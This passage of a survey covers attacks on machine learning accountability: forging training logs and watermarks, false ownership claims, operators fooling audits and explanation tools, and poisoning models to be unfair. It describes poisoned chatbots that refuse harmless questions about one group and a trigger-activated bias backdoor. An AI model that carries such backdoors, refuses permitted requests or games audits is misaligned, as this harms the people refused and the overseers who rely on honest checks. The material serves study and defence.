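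Suliman and colleagues think this standard is too strict for general use. Zero error is possible if the verifier has the original hardware and software, and may be appropriate for sensitive data such as medical records. An honest log would fail the test on other machines. They measured the errors that honest repetition produces, for three kinds of neural network on tables, images and text, and compared them with those from published forging attacks. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the threshold at ordinary hardware noise would therefore catch these attacks.

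Suliman and colleagues also examined whether a better attack could produce exactly the same update from different data. For simple networks, this means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most are useless, because a forged image must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a valid label. The researchers conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. They have not proved this, so better forgeries may still be possible.

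*The Measure of Deception* gives another reason for doubt by showing that batches capable of forging a given update are extremely rare under any ordinary distribution of data. A forger therefore has to use very unusual examples, which statistical tests on the logged batches could expose. The experiment by Thudi and colleagues used ordinary digits from the same dataset as substitutes, but these reproduced the update only approximately, so the two results need not conflict. If both hold, a forger must choose between ordinary examples, which leave an error that a strict verifier can measure, and examples that remove the error but look unusual.

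Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its input data. But a firm that trains on a forged batch also carries out a correct calculation, so such a proof can't rule out forgery by itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore defines forging as a game that the adversary wins by finding a permitted batch whose gradient is close enough to that of a batch containing deleted data. It also adds defences against two known ways of finding such a batch. The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of training has been their overhead. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues considered these proofs a valid answer to their own attacks but expected the overhead to be overwhelming.

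On this evidence, the published forging attacks mainly threaten careless verifiers. But a careful verifier needs the complete log, the training data, and a good estimate of the hardware's noise. The nurse has none of these, so she depends on someone else to check.

### Claiming someone else's model

Training logs are often unavailable in ownership disputes, so researchers have developed evidence that an accuser can obtain by sending inputs to a suspect model, without access to its weights. One kind is a watermark, which the owner creates by training the model to give specific, odd answers to secret inputs. Another is a fingerprint, a set of inputs to which the owner's model and its copies should respond alike, while unrelated models should respond differently.

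Most of this work assumes that the accuser is honest and the suspect may be a thief. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and Zhang (2023) considered a dishonest accuser who did not train the suspect model and a suspect who did not copy anything. The accuser departs from the prescribed procedure by using adversarial examples that transfer as its secret inputs, meaning they cause the same mistakes in many independently trained models. When the suspect model makes those mistakes, it appears to be a copy.

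Suppose, for example, that the evidence consists of 20 secret images with labels chosen at random from ten, and that a suspect model counts as stolen if it gives the secret label for at least 15 of them. If an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching each label, independently, it will reach 15 about once in 100 billion tries. That error rate no longer applies if the accuser instead picks images that each fool 90% of independent models into giving the label the accuser wants. An unrelated model then reaches 15 about 99% of the time, again assuming that matches are independent.

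Liu and Zhang report that their attack always succeeded against schemes that follow the general pattern they describe. It also worked against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image recognition service. They argue that preventing false claims in such schemes is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples. That would be discouraging, because researchers had been trying to prevent those examples for years.

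*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three recent fingerprinting methods. By the methods' own measures, independent models were about as similar to the accuser's model after the attack as real copies were, or more similar. The paper proposes a "targeted" fingerprint as a defence.

Registering the evidence in advance doesn't prevent false ownership claims. The accuser in *FIT-Print* registers its fingerprint properly, then uses it to claim another developer's model. A timestamp proves that the inputs existed on a certain date, but not that they identify only the accuser's model. If the fingerprint transfers well enough, an accuser might even win a claim against a model trained after the registration.

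An innocent developer's best defence would be a training log. If the software firm can repeat the training steps from random weights to the credit model, the accuser has to explain how the firm copied a model it can show it trained itself. An accuser who can only send queries to the model could not prepare a competing log, because the attacks on proof-of-learning require the final weights. This defence has not been tested in the work described here, and it helps only developers who kept such a log from the start.

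### Watermarks in text

A watermark can also identify text that a language model writes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a widely studied scheme in 2023. Before the model produces each token (a word or part of a word), the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader doesn't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens.

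If T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is its standard deviation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, a text without a watermark should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, then z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. If the tokens behaved independently, a count that high would occur by chance in roughly one in a billion texts without a watermark.

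A high z is therefore strong evidence that something favoured the green tokens, but it doesn't show that the operator's model did, because text from any source with the same preference gets the same score. The calculation is also only as reliable as its assumption about how the text arose, as with the secret images in an ownership dispute.

### Removal hides the source, spoofing frames it

Someone who wants to pass off generated text as their own has to remove the watermark, for example by paraphrasing. Suppose a paraphrase leaves half of the 200 tokens unchanged. That half has about 45 green tokens, and the reworded half has about 25 by chance. The total is then about 70, and z falls to 3.3. A detector that requires z > 4 would miss the watermark, so the text's source would stay hidden, much as a poisoner does when tracing identifies nobody.

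In spoofing, an adversary produces text that carries a model's watermark, although the model did not generate the text or the adversary has since altered it. The detector then wrongly attributes the text to the model's operator. *DITTO* (2025), which presents one such attack, calls spoofing a distinct and more malicious threat than watermark removal and says it has received less attention. Research on model ownership has a similar imbalance, since most schemes guard against thieves who conceal that they stole a model, and fewer guard against people who falsely accuse others of theft.

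The easiest form of spoofing starts with genuine output. Say the lender's chatbot writes the nurse a watermarked letter telling her that she may appeal, and someone changes a few words so that it insults her. If the adversary replaces three tokens, and each replacement also disturbs the green list for the next token, the text loses at most six green tokens. It still has at least 84, so z is at least about 5.6. Pang and colleagues described this as a piggyback attack in 2024, according to *DualGuard* (2025), a paper on defences. The attack works because a good watermark is designed to survive small edits, so that it is hard to remove.

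Writing new text with a forged watermark requires more knowledge. In an early attack, Sadasivan and colleagues worked out which tokens were on the green and red lists, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025). Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that an adversary can learn the watermark's rules by querying the model. The adversary can then use those rules to forge a watermark or to remove one. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks on watermarks, describes a method called DE-MARK that does both, steering text towards the favoured tokens to forge a watermark and away from them to remove it. Keeping the rules secret therefore helps against both forgery and removal, while a defence that only makes the watermark more robust can make piggybacking easier.

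More recent attacks don't need to recover the rules explicitly. *DITTO* uses the fact that a model trained on watermarked text tends to pick up the watermark. The adversary trains its own model on output from the victim's model, then uses it to generate text, such as fake news, that a detector attributes to the victim. The attack works on several types of watermark, and the adversary can strengthen the forged watermark without an obvious loss of text quality.

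*RLSpoofer* (2026) trains a fairly small language model, with 4 billion weights, to rewrite text so that it resembles watermarked text, without access to the watermark's details or the detector. After training on only 100 pairs of examples, the model fooled the detector of one scheme, PF-Watermark, 62.0% of the time. An earlier method trained on 10,000 examples succeeded 6.0% of the time. Other schemes may be harder to forge.

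As with poisoning, a partial success rate may be enough for an adversary who can try several times. If successes were independent, three attempts would produce at least one accepted forgery about 95% of the time. The operator would have to rebut all three attempts.

### Defences against forged watermarks

Several defences tie the watermark to the meaning of the text. Liu and Bu derive the watermark from that meaning, which makes it harder to forge by listing favoured tokens. An and colleagues train the component that encodes the meaning to respond to changes that distort it and ignore harmless rephrasing. In the nurse's case, changing the letter into an insult should then destroy the watermark, but an honest paraphrase should not. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* describes this as a better trade-off between robustness and security, so some tension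 remains.

*DualGuard* criticises a defence of this kind because it only clears the operator. The detector reports the insulting letter as unwatermarked but does not flag it as malicious or help trace its source. DualGuard instead uses two watermark signals, one standard and one adversarial, and claims to be the first watermark that can detect and trace spoofing. In the terms used for poisoned data, it tries both to prevent framing and to find the culprit. The claim is recent, and the history of tracing systems for retrieval is a reason to wait for independent attacks before relying on it.

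*MarkSec*, from September 2026, still treats stealing, removal and spoofing as separate threats that an evaluation has to cover. For now, watermarks are more useful for sorting large amounts of text than for assigning blame. A spam filter or search engine can tolerate some forged watermarks. An employer who wants to dismiss someone over a generated letter, or a court deciding who wrote a libel, needs evidence that the accused could not plausibly attribute to someone else.

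Successful spoofing also gives guilty operators an excuse. If the lender's chatbot did insult the nurse, the lender can point to the published attacks and say that somebody forged the watermark. She cannot refute this with the detector's score, because a good forgery would have the same score. In the green-list scheme, the operator also holds the secret key, so it could produce watermarked text and blame a customer for generating it.

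Piggybacking fails against a digital signature, because changing a single word of a signed letter invalidates the signature. But anyone can remove a signature by copying the text without it, so the lack of a signature doesn't prove anything about a letter's origin. The nurse could prove that the lender sent the insult only if the lender had signed it.

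## Can the operator of a model deceive an auditor?

A lender can mislead a regulator who asks how its credit model treats applicants, because the lender runs the model, keeps the records and usually knows when an audit is under way. The operator is the attacker in this case, whereas most research on attacks treats it as the victim. The victim here may be the regulator who approves the model, a customer who pays for it, or a person it is used to judge. Such deception violates the goal of auditability, which is an outsider's ability to check a system and get a true answer.

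Companies have already deceived inspectors with ordinary software. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under test than on the road, and consider the same deception equally possible in machine learning. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a case that Reuters reported in 2025, involving Meta's searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the words that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then gave a false impression of how well Meta was filtering scams.

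### What an audit by queries measures

An auditor who can't see the lender's code or training data can still submit test applications and count the approvals. A common measure is the difference in approval rates between two groups,

d = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each group that the model approves. Suppose the regulator submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the model approves 120 of the men and 80 of the women. The gap is 60% − 40%, or 20 points. With samples of this size the standard error is about 5 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. If the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, the lender fails.

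Now suppose that the lender recognises 90% of the test applications, perhaps because they all arrive from one account in the same week. It approves men and women at the same rate on those and treats the remaining 10% as usual. The auditor then measures

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points,

and the lender passes. A larger audit would not help, because the estimate would only settle more firmly on 2 points. Nor can the auditor correct for the deception without knowing what share of the queries the lender recognised.

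A lender that recognises the whole audit can cheat with far fewer changes. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to pass, it must change at least

(|d| − ε) · n

answers, where ε is the tolerated gap and n is the number of queries in the smaller group. For this lender that is 0.15 × 200 = 30 answers out of 400, and approving 30 of the women it would normally refuse is indeed enough. An operator that is only one point over the limit needs to change two answers. Unbalanced audits are easier still to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 test applicants were women, six changed answers would hide the same 15 points.

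### Explanations that hide the reason

A regulator may also ask why the model refuses people. Complex models are hard to understand, so operators often supply a simpler model that imitates the real one, such as a short list of if-then rules. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that an operator can choose an imitation that looks fairer than the original. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values.

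Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK,

where disagreement is the share of decisions on which the rules and the real model differ, unfairness is the gap in favourable decisions between two groups, and K is the number of rules. Raising β makes the search favour rules that look fair, and raising λ makes it favour short lists. The program produces many candidates and the operator picks a convenient one.

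Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two models, one predicting high incomes from United States census records and one predicting reoffending from Florida criminal records. They imagined a group of people who sue over a model's decisions about them and demand an explanation. They limited the candidate explanations to those at most half as unfair as the real model, then chose the one that agreed with the real model most often.

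| Model | Gap in the real model | Gap in the explanation | Decisions on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second in the real income model and last in its explanation. Race fell from fifth in the reoffending model to thirteenth in its explanation. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For every rejected woman tested in the income data, the program found rules that reproduced her rejection and showed no gender gap among people similar to her.

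A regulator who compared the reoffending rules with the real decisions would find a mismatch in one case out of four, which ought to raise suspicion. The rules with 90.8% agreement are more convincing, but they still differ from the real model on 9.2% of decisions, which leaves plenty of room for deception. If the two groups were the same size, changing 3.6% of the decisions could narrow the gap between them by 7.2 points. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation accurately shows whether the model discriminates.

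The rules in the 2019 experiments fitted new cases slightly less well than the cases in the lawsuit, so a growing group of complainants might expose them. But in a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations can also justify later unfair decisions and can transfer from one black-box model to another. They concluded that detection will be difficult in practice. They proposed instead measuring how widely unfairness varies among all the explanations that fit a model well, which shows how much choice a dishonest operator has.

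### Misleading the auditor's own tools

Auditors can produce their own explanations instead of relying on the operator's. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of one application and record how the model's answer changes. They then fit a simple formula that estimates how much each feature contributed to the original answer.

Many of the altered copies don't look like real applications. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this with a model that includes a detector for altered copies. The model discriminates when an input looks like a real application and applies a harmless rule when it looks like an altered copy. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from altered copies, so they describe the harmless rule.

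The researchers started from models that decided purely on race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, on crime in American communities and on German loan applicants. When they used one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked it as the most important feature for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The decoy was less effective against SHAP, displacing race or gender from first place for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of loan applicants. With two decoys, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities.

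The disguised models built for LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the originals. Those built for SHAP agreed with the originals only 75% to 91% of the time, so the operator had to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest. The operator also has to guess which tool the auditor will use, because models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. The attack also needs a good detector, especially against LIME, where it worked reliably only once the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) passed about 0.8.

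The attack hides the reason for the decisions but not the decisions themselves. A model that sorts people purely by race has the largest possible gap in outcomes between groups, and a regulator who counted its answers on real cases would notice immediately. An audit of outcomes is therefore a good check on an audit of explanations, provided that the operator doesn't recognise the auditor's queries.

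Researchers have proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025), but a tool that resists tampering would not solve the whole problem, because explanation methods often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that belonging to the favoured group would have changed the decision, or it could tell her only that doubling her income would have changed it. Both statements may be true of the model, so nobody could show that the bank lied, but the second gives her no reason to contest the refusal. The paper lists avoiding blame among an operator's possible motives.

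### Choosing a model for the answer it gives

The operator can also choose the model itself. Many different models can predict repayment almost equally well and still disagree about particular people. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied operators who exploit this. In what they call soft manipulation, the operator trains many ordinary models, for example with different settings or features, and keeps the one that gives the answer it wants. In hard manipulation, the operator edits the parameters of a trained model.

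Hard manipulation can target a single person. In a model built from decision trees, each applicant's score is the sum of the values at the leaves, or branch ends, that she reaches. If the model has enough leaves, the operator can raise some of these values and lower others so that the changes cancel out for everybody on record except the target. Chou and colleagues prove that this works for any model whose final step is a weighted sum of learned features, as long as no combination of the other people's feature values reproduces the target's. Most large models meet this condition.

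They tested it on four datasets, two of them about credit, and allowed the average squared error of the predicted probabilities to rise by at most 1%. Within that limit, they could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one. They could move a prediction to an extreme, above 90% or below 10%, for 99.9% of people in two of the datasets but only 30% in the German credit data. The difference is probably because that dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so changing one prediction affects the average error more.

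An auditor with more access can catch more kinds of manipulation. Queries and documentation reveal neither hard nor soft manipulation. With the training data and code, the auditor can detect hard manipulation, because rerunning the code produces the unedited model. Soft manipulation remains hidden, because the chosen model did come from the disclosed code and data. Detecting it requires the operator to register its plan for choosing a model before starting, and the auditor to check the result against that plan. These conclusions assume that the operator will describe its methods vaguely but won't risk the penalty for an outright lie.

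This is worse for the nurse than an unfair average. A lender that edited its model to refuse only her would pass any audit of approval rates, because a single refusal barely changes them.

### Selling one model and serving another

A provider that sells access to a language model over the internet can deceive customers more simply, by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one they chose. This might be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits and so needs less memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods let customers detect such substitutions, but did not measure how often providers make them.

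| Method | Result | How a provider can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise a model's style | 49% to 52% accuracy on quantized copies, where guessing gives 50% | Serve a quantized copy |
| Asking the model what it is | Usually names its family and developer, but rarely its size or quantization | Add a hidden instruction to claim another identity |
| A statistical comparison of many outputs | Some success with larger models, very little with smaller ones | Substitute on only 20% of requests |
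| Scores on standard tests | On one test, 78.2% for the original and 77.8% for the quantized copy | Recognise the test questions and send them to the real model |
| Comparing the probability of each word | The strongest method that uses software alone | Stop publishing the probabilities |

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, even with an honest provider. Cai and colleagues sent the same 100 queries to two models they ran themselves and to commercial services, with randomness switched off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

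Whether a quantized copy does harm depends on what counts as harm. If the copy scores 77.8% instead of the original's 78.2%, most customers lose little beyond the price difference. Scientists who need to repeat an experiment lose more, and so does anyone who relies on safety tests of the original.

A more recent method does better against cruder substitutions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. Its test repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the auditor can compare the relay's choices with those from the official service. With five questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates when a relay replaced one of 16 models with another on every request. Each audit cost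 less than five cents in an analysis of four of the models.

The test needs an official service that the auditor trusts, so it can't show that the developer is honest. A changed system prompt can also cause a false alarm. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay that receives the same odd question dozens of times could detect the audit and route those requests to the real model. This is the same trick that the lender uses with the 90% of queries.

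There is some evidence that substitution happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, and found signs that some of them may make false claims about the model they serve. Three services are too few to estimate how common substitution is, and the findings don't extend to the large official providers.

Specialised hardware offers a stronger check. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one slowed a small model's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one request. But the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to install the equipment.

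### Flexible models are harder to audit

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an auditor can prevent the operator from cheating by choosing the right queries. The operator in this study answers an audit honestly and then changes its model. The new model must give the same answers to the audit's questions, because the auditor could ask them again.

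An auditor can infer many of a simple model's answers from a few. If the lender approves everyone above some income, learning that it approves an applicant who earns 30,000 shows that it approves everyone who earns more. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor can't infer any answer from the others. Suppose an auditor tests 200 of 5,000 men and 200 of 5,000 women, and sees 100 approvals in each group. The lender could then switch to a model that repeats those 400 answers but approves all the remaining men and refuses all the remaining women. It would approve 98% of men and 2% of women, a gap of 96 points, and testing the same people again would not reveal the change.

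The general result doesn't depend on that particular model, which no lender would want. Godinot and colleagues prove that when a model can fit any answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random. They also prove this for models that can match a large number of arbitrary answers and still predict well. Their experiments confirmed that more flexible models leave an operator more room for manipulation.

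Even this analysis gives the auditor considerable advantages. It assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the operator uses and which group each person belongs to, and that the operator always answers the same query the same way. The operator could make auditing easier by using a simpler model, though its predictions might be less accurate. If the operator doesn't, Godinot and colleagues conclude, the regulator needs more than the ability to query the model. A clever querying method exists for simpler models, but it requires training many copies of the model, and nobody had tried it on large models.

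### Audits that hide the questions

The 2026 proposal by Godinot and colleagues aims to stop the operator from learning which cases count. It has three steps:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000 applications.
2. The lender records its model's answer to every candidate and sends the regulator a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
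3. The regulator picks 400 candidates at random and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

In the last step, the regulator sends an encrypted request that marks the position of the answer it wants. The lender combines the request with the whole table of answers by matrix multiplication and returns an encrypted result that only the regulator can read. The lender doesn't learn which answer it sent, and the regulator learns no more about the model than it would in an ordinary audit.

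The lender still knows that all 2,000 cases are candidates and can falsify any of them. To catch it, the regulator adds canaries, which are cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance because someone submitted them earlier as a normal customer. If the lender falsifies a share s of the answers, k canaries expose it with probability

1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ,

where q is the probability that the lender fails to recognise a given canary.

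In an ordinary audit, the lender with the 20-point gap had to falsify 30 of 400 answers, or 7.5%. When the audit set is hidden, the lender doesn't know which cases the regulator will count, so it needs a safety margin in case the randomly selected cases show a larger gap than the full set. By the paper's formula, passing with 95% confidence requires a margin of about 21 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The best the lender can do is remove the whole gap by falsifying 200 of the 2,000 answers, or 10%. With 20 canaries and q = 0.8, this increase in falsified answers raises the probability of catching the lender from about 71% to 81%.

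That is a modest improvement. The published experiments, which use three datasets and an operator that wants to hide half of its gap, show larger improvements. With 50 canaries, the chance of detecting racial disparity in a model of reoffending rose from 68% to 90%. For a model of hate speech, where the gap between language groups was small and one group made up only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, so the operator would almost certainly have escaped detection either way. These figures come from applying the formulas to trained models, not from trials with people trying to cheat. They also assume a cautious operator that makes as many changes as the theorem shows are enough to pass reliably. A lender willing to gamble could make fewer.

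The method takes little computing. The retrieval steps took about a thousandth of a second on the smallest table tested, which is much larger than a table of 2,000 yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds on an 8-gigabyte table. The more serious requirements are a regulator that can compel the lender to take part and candidates that resemble the lender's real applicants. The canaries matter most, since only they link the recorded answers to the model used on customers. The nurse's application might make a good canary, because the lender has already refused it.

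### Proof without disclosure

Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its inputs, can also be used in an audit. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model but can't later be matched to a different one. It can then prove that this model produced the refusal when given the nurse's application. The regulator checks the proof without seeing the model's weights. If every customer's decision came with such a proof, the lender could no longer show one model to the regulator and use another on the public.

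Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for producing these proofs as a routine part of running a model. Another system covers the training of decision trees under a fairness requirement, and a third certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use, so there is no need to agree on a representative set of test cases.

As with proofs of training, the main drawback is the amount of computation. The proof system has to rewrite the whole model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and operations that don't fit this form need extra machinery. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make sense for audits on demand, where a regulator asks about particular decisions, and compare them with methods that need less computation for continuous use. One such method, IMMACULATE, proves only a random sample of the answers. If a provider used a different model for 300 requests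 and had to prove its answers to a random 1% of all requests, the chance that the sample would include at least one of those 300 is about 95%. This works only if the provider can't predict which requests the auditor will sample.

Every proof also depends on the model the lender committed to and the data it entered. A proof would not reveal that the broker had left a zero off the nurse's salary. If the lender had edited the model to refuse her before committing to it, the proof of her refusal would still be valid.

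## What is known about attacks on fairness, reliability, user control and assurance?

Someone outside the lender could bias a credit model before the lender commits to it. For example, a data supplier could send records that train the model to refuse more women, and a regulator who found the disparity would probably blame the lender.

None of the lists of security goals compared earlier includes fairness. In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) sort technologies for building trustworthy systems into fairness, explainability, auditability, and safety and security. Their definition of safety technologies mentions malicious attackers, but their definition of fairness technologies mentions only detecting, preventing and mitigating discrimination and bias. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) similarly observe in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic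 Fairness* that most methods for making models fair assume a benevolent developer.

Fairness still meets the definition of a security goal, because a credit model should treat men and women fairly even if a supplier tries to make it discriminate.

### Poisoning that accuracy does not reveal

Accuracy is a poor warning sign of unfairness because it averages over everyone. Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them women, and poisoning makes the model refuse 100 women who would have repaid. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, while the approval rate for women falls by ten.

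Solans and colleagues designed a poisoning attack to produce this kind of damage. They defined fairness as the ratio of the rates at which two groups get the favourable outcome. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. A lender that approves 40% of women and 60% of men has a ratio of 0.67, which would fail that test.

The adversary takes a real record, flips its label, adds it to the training data and retrains the model. It then adjusts the record's features, within the range found in the real data, in whichever direction increases

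Σ ℓ(disadvantaged) + λ Σ ℓ(advantaged),

where ℓ is the model's error on clean records that the adversary has set aside and relabelled. The adversary labels everyone in the disadvantaged group as deserving approval and everyone in the advantaged group as deserving refusal, so the error is highest when the model does the opposite. The constant λ balances the sizes of the two groups.

The attack was tested on 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS, a set of Florida criminal records, with 6,167 people. It increased unfairness on all the synthetic datasets, especially where the two groups already differed a lot. On COMPAS it also worked for an adversary who had only similar data and an imitation of the target model. Once the poison exceeded about 20%, though, this weaker adversary's results became erratic and accuracy fell enough for someone to notice. Poisoning designed only to lower accuracy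 harmed fairness much less.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler method called anchoring. In credit data, the adversary picks a man with a bad credit label and adds near-copies of him with good labels. The adversary also picks a woman with a good label and adds near-copies of her with bad labels. The model then learns to approve more men and refuse more women. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an adversary might profit from biased loan decisions, or might want to discredit a government agency by making its model unfair.

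Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, later compared random anchoring with a stronger attack of their own. Each attack generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records. For anchoring, the adversary kept either the set that left the model most accurate or the set that made it most unfair. Chan and Tong's attack balanced the two aims. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple and widely used model, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean records. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, both in percentage points.

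| Dataset | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | Anchoring, chosen for unfairness | Chan and Tong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | +2.5, −1.3 | −6.5, +37.2 | −23.5, +78.2 |
| Survey of drug use | −5.7, +18.4 | −14.5, +38.5 | −24.4, +78.7 |
| COMPAS | −0.3, +15.5 | −13.4, +60.8 | −28.1, +76.8 |

Of the nine results, only the anchoring attack on COMPAS that the adversary chose for accuracy shows a much wider gap with almost no change in accuracy. The same method slightly narrowed the gap in the German data, although that test set has only about 200 people, so a change of 2.5 points is five people. Poison made up half of the training data, which is more than most suppliers could provide. At this amount, Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy much more than earlier attacks did, although they describe the loss as often comparable or only slightly worse.

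An adversary who wants to stay hidden can make a model only so unfair. Chan and Tong prove that enough poison can make naive Bayes, another simple model, predict the favourable outcome for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. By their figures for COMPAS, such a model would be right about only 51% of people, which a lender would notice if it checked accuracy at all.

### Unfair partners in joint training

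When banks train a model together through federated learning, a malicious bank can control its own training completely. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single malicious client increased disparity by up to 90% in earlier work by Kasyap and colleagues. Defences that look for inaccurate contributions miss this attack because the malicious client's model remains accurate.

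Trivedi and colleagues treat fairness explicitly as something to protect from an adversary. They define a game in which the adversary tries to spread bias while keeping its influence on the shared model, and their defence gives client k the weight

(η − Fₖ) / Σ(η − Fⱼ),

where Fₖ is the gap between groups in the rate at which the client's model correctly gives people the favourable outcome, and η is a number slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, a client with a gap of 0.85 and two clients with gaps of 0.22 get weights of about 9%, 45% and 45%. On Taiwanese credit data, the method cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored the size of each client's dataset.

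Trivedi and colleagues assume, however, that each client reports its own gap honestly. If the biased client in this example reported 0.22 instead of 0.85, its weight would rise from 9% to a third. Trivedi and colleagues leave this attack out of scope and say that preventing it would require proof that the client computed the score correctly. Their method also offers no protection if the honest clients are already unfair. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with FairTrade, which they consider the strongest published defence against this kind of attack.

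### Fairness attacks on language models

An adversary can make a chatbot discriminate by teaching it to refuse harmless questions about a particular group. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests by showing them examples of such requests paired with apologies. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added examples that pair harmless questions about one group with apologies, and the same questions about other groups with helpful answers. With 1% poisoned data, a medical chatbot refused health questions from one racial group often enough to create a 23-point gap. The same method produced a 27-point gap against graduates of a particular university in a system for selecting job applicants, although university is not usually a legally protected characteristic.

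Filters for harmful text don't catch this attack, because a polite refusal looks harmless. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a similar problem when models do answer. A few poisoned examples led two small models to give more stereotyped responses to prompts in African American English, even when a standard toxicity detector gave the responses low scores.

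An adversary can also hide the bias behind a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, built a backdoor that makes a model less accurate for one group when the trigger is present, and designed it to survive further training by whoever downloads the model. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, the accuracy gap between groups was still above 27 points after two more rounds of training, while the gaps from two older backdoors had fallen to single digits. Without the trigger, the model was more than 95% accurate and the gap was below 1.5 points, so an ordinary fairness audit would find almost nothing. Mixing old examples into new training, a common way to help models remember earlier tasks, made the backdoor stronger.

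*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) demonstrates an attack on diffusion language models that leaves their weights unchanged. These models write by filling in hidden words and revising their guesses several times. An adversary with access to the model's internal calculations can watch these guesses and push them towards a chosen group. On questions where the right answer was that there was not enough information, the attack raised one model's preference for the chosen group from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points. The paper concludes that auditors should examine both the model and the system that runs it.

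### Is unfairness only a loss of integrity?

Most of these attacks are also attacks on system integrity, because the attacker alters the training data or interferes with the model. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies how poisoning harms particular subgroups in settings such as malware detection, where fairness may hardly matter. The technique is the same whether the subgroup is women or a type of computer file, so one could argue that fairness doesn't need its own column.

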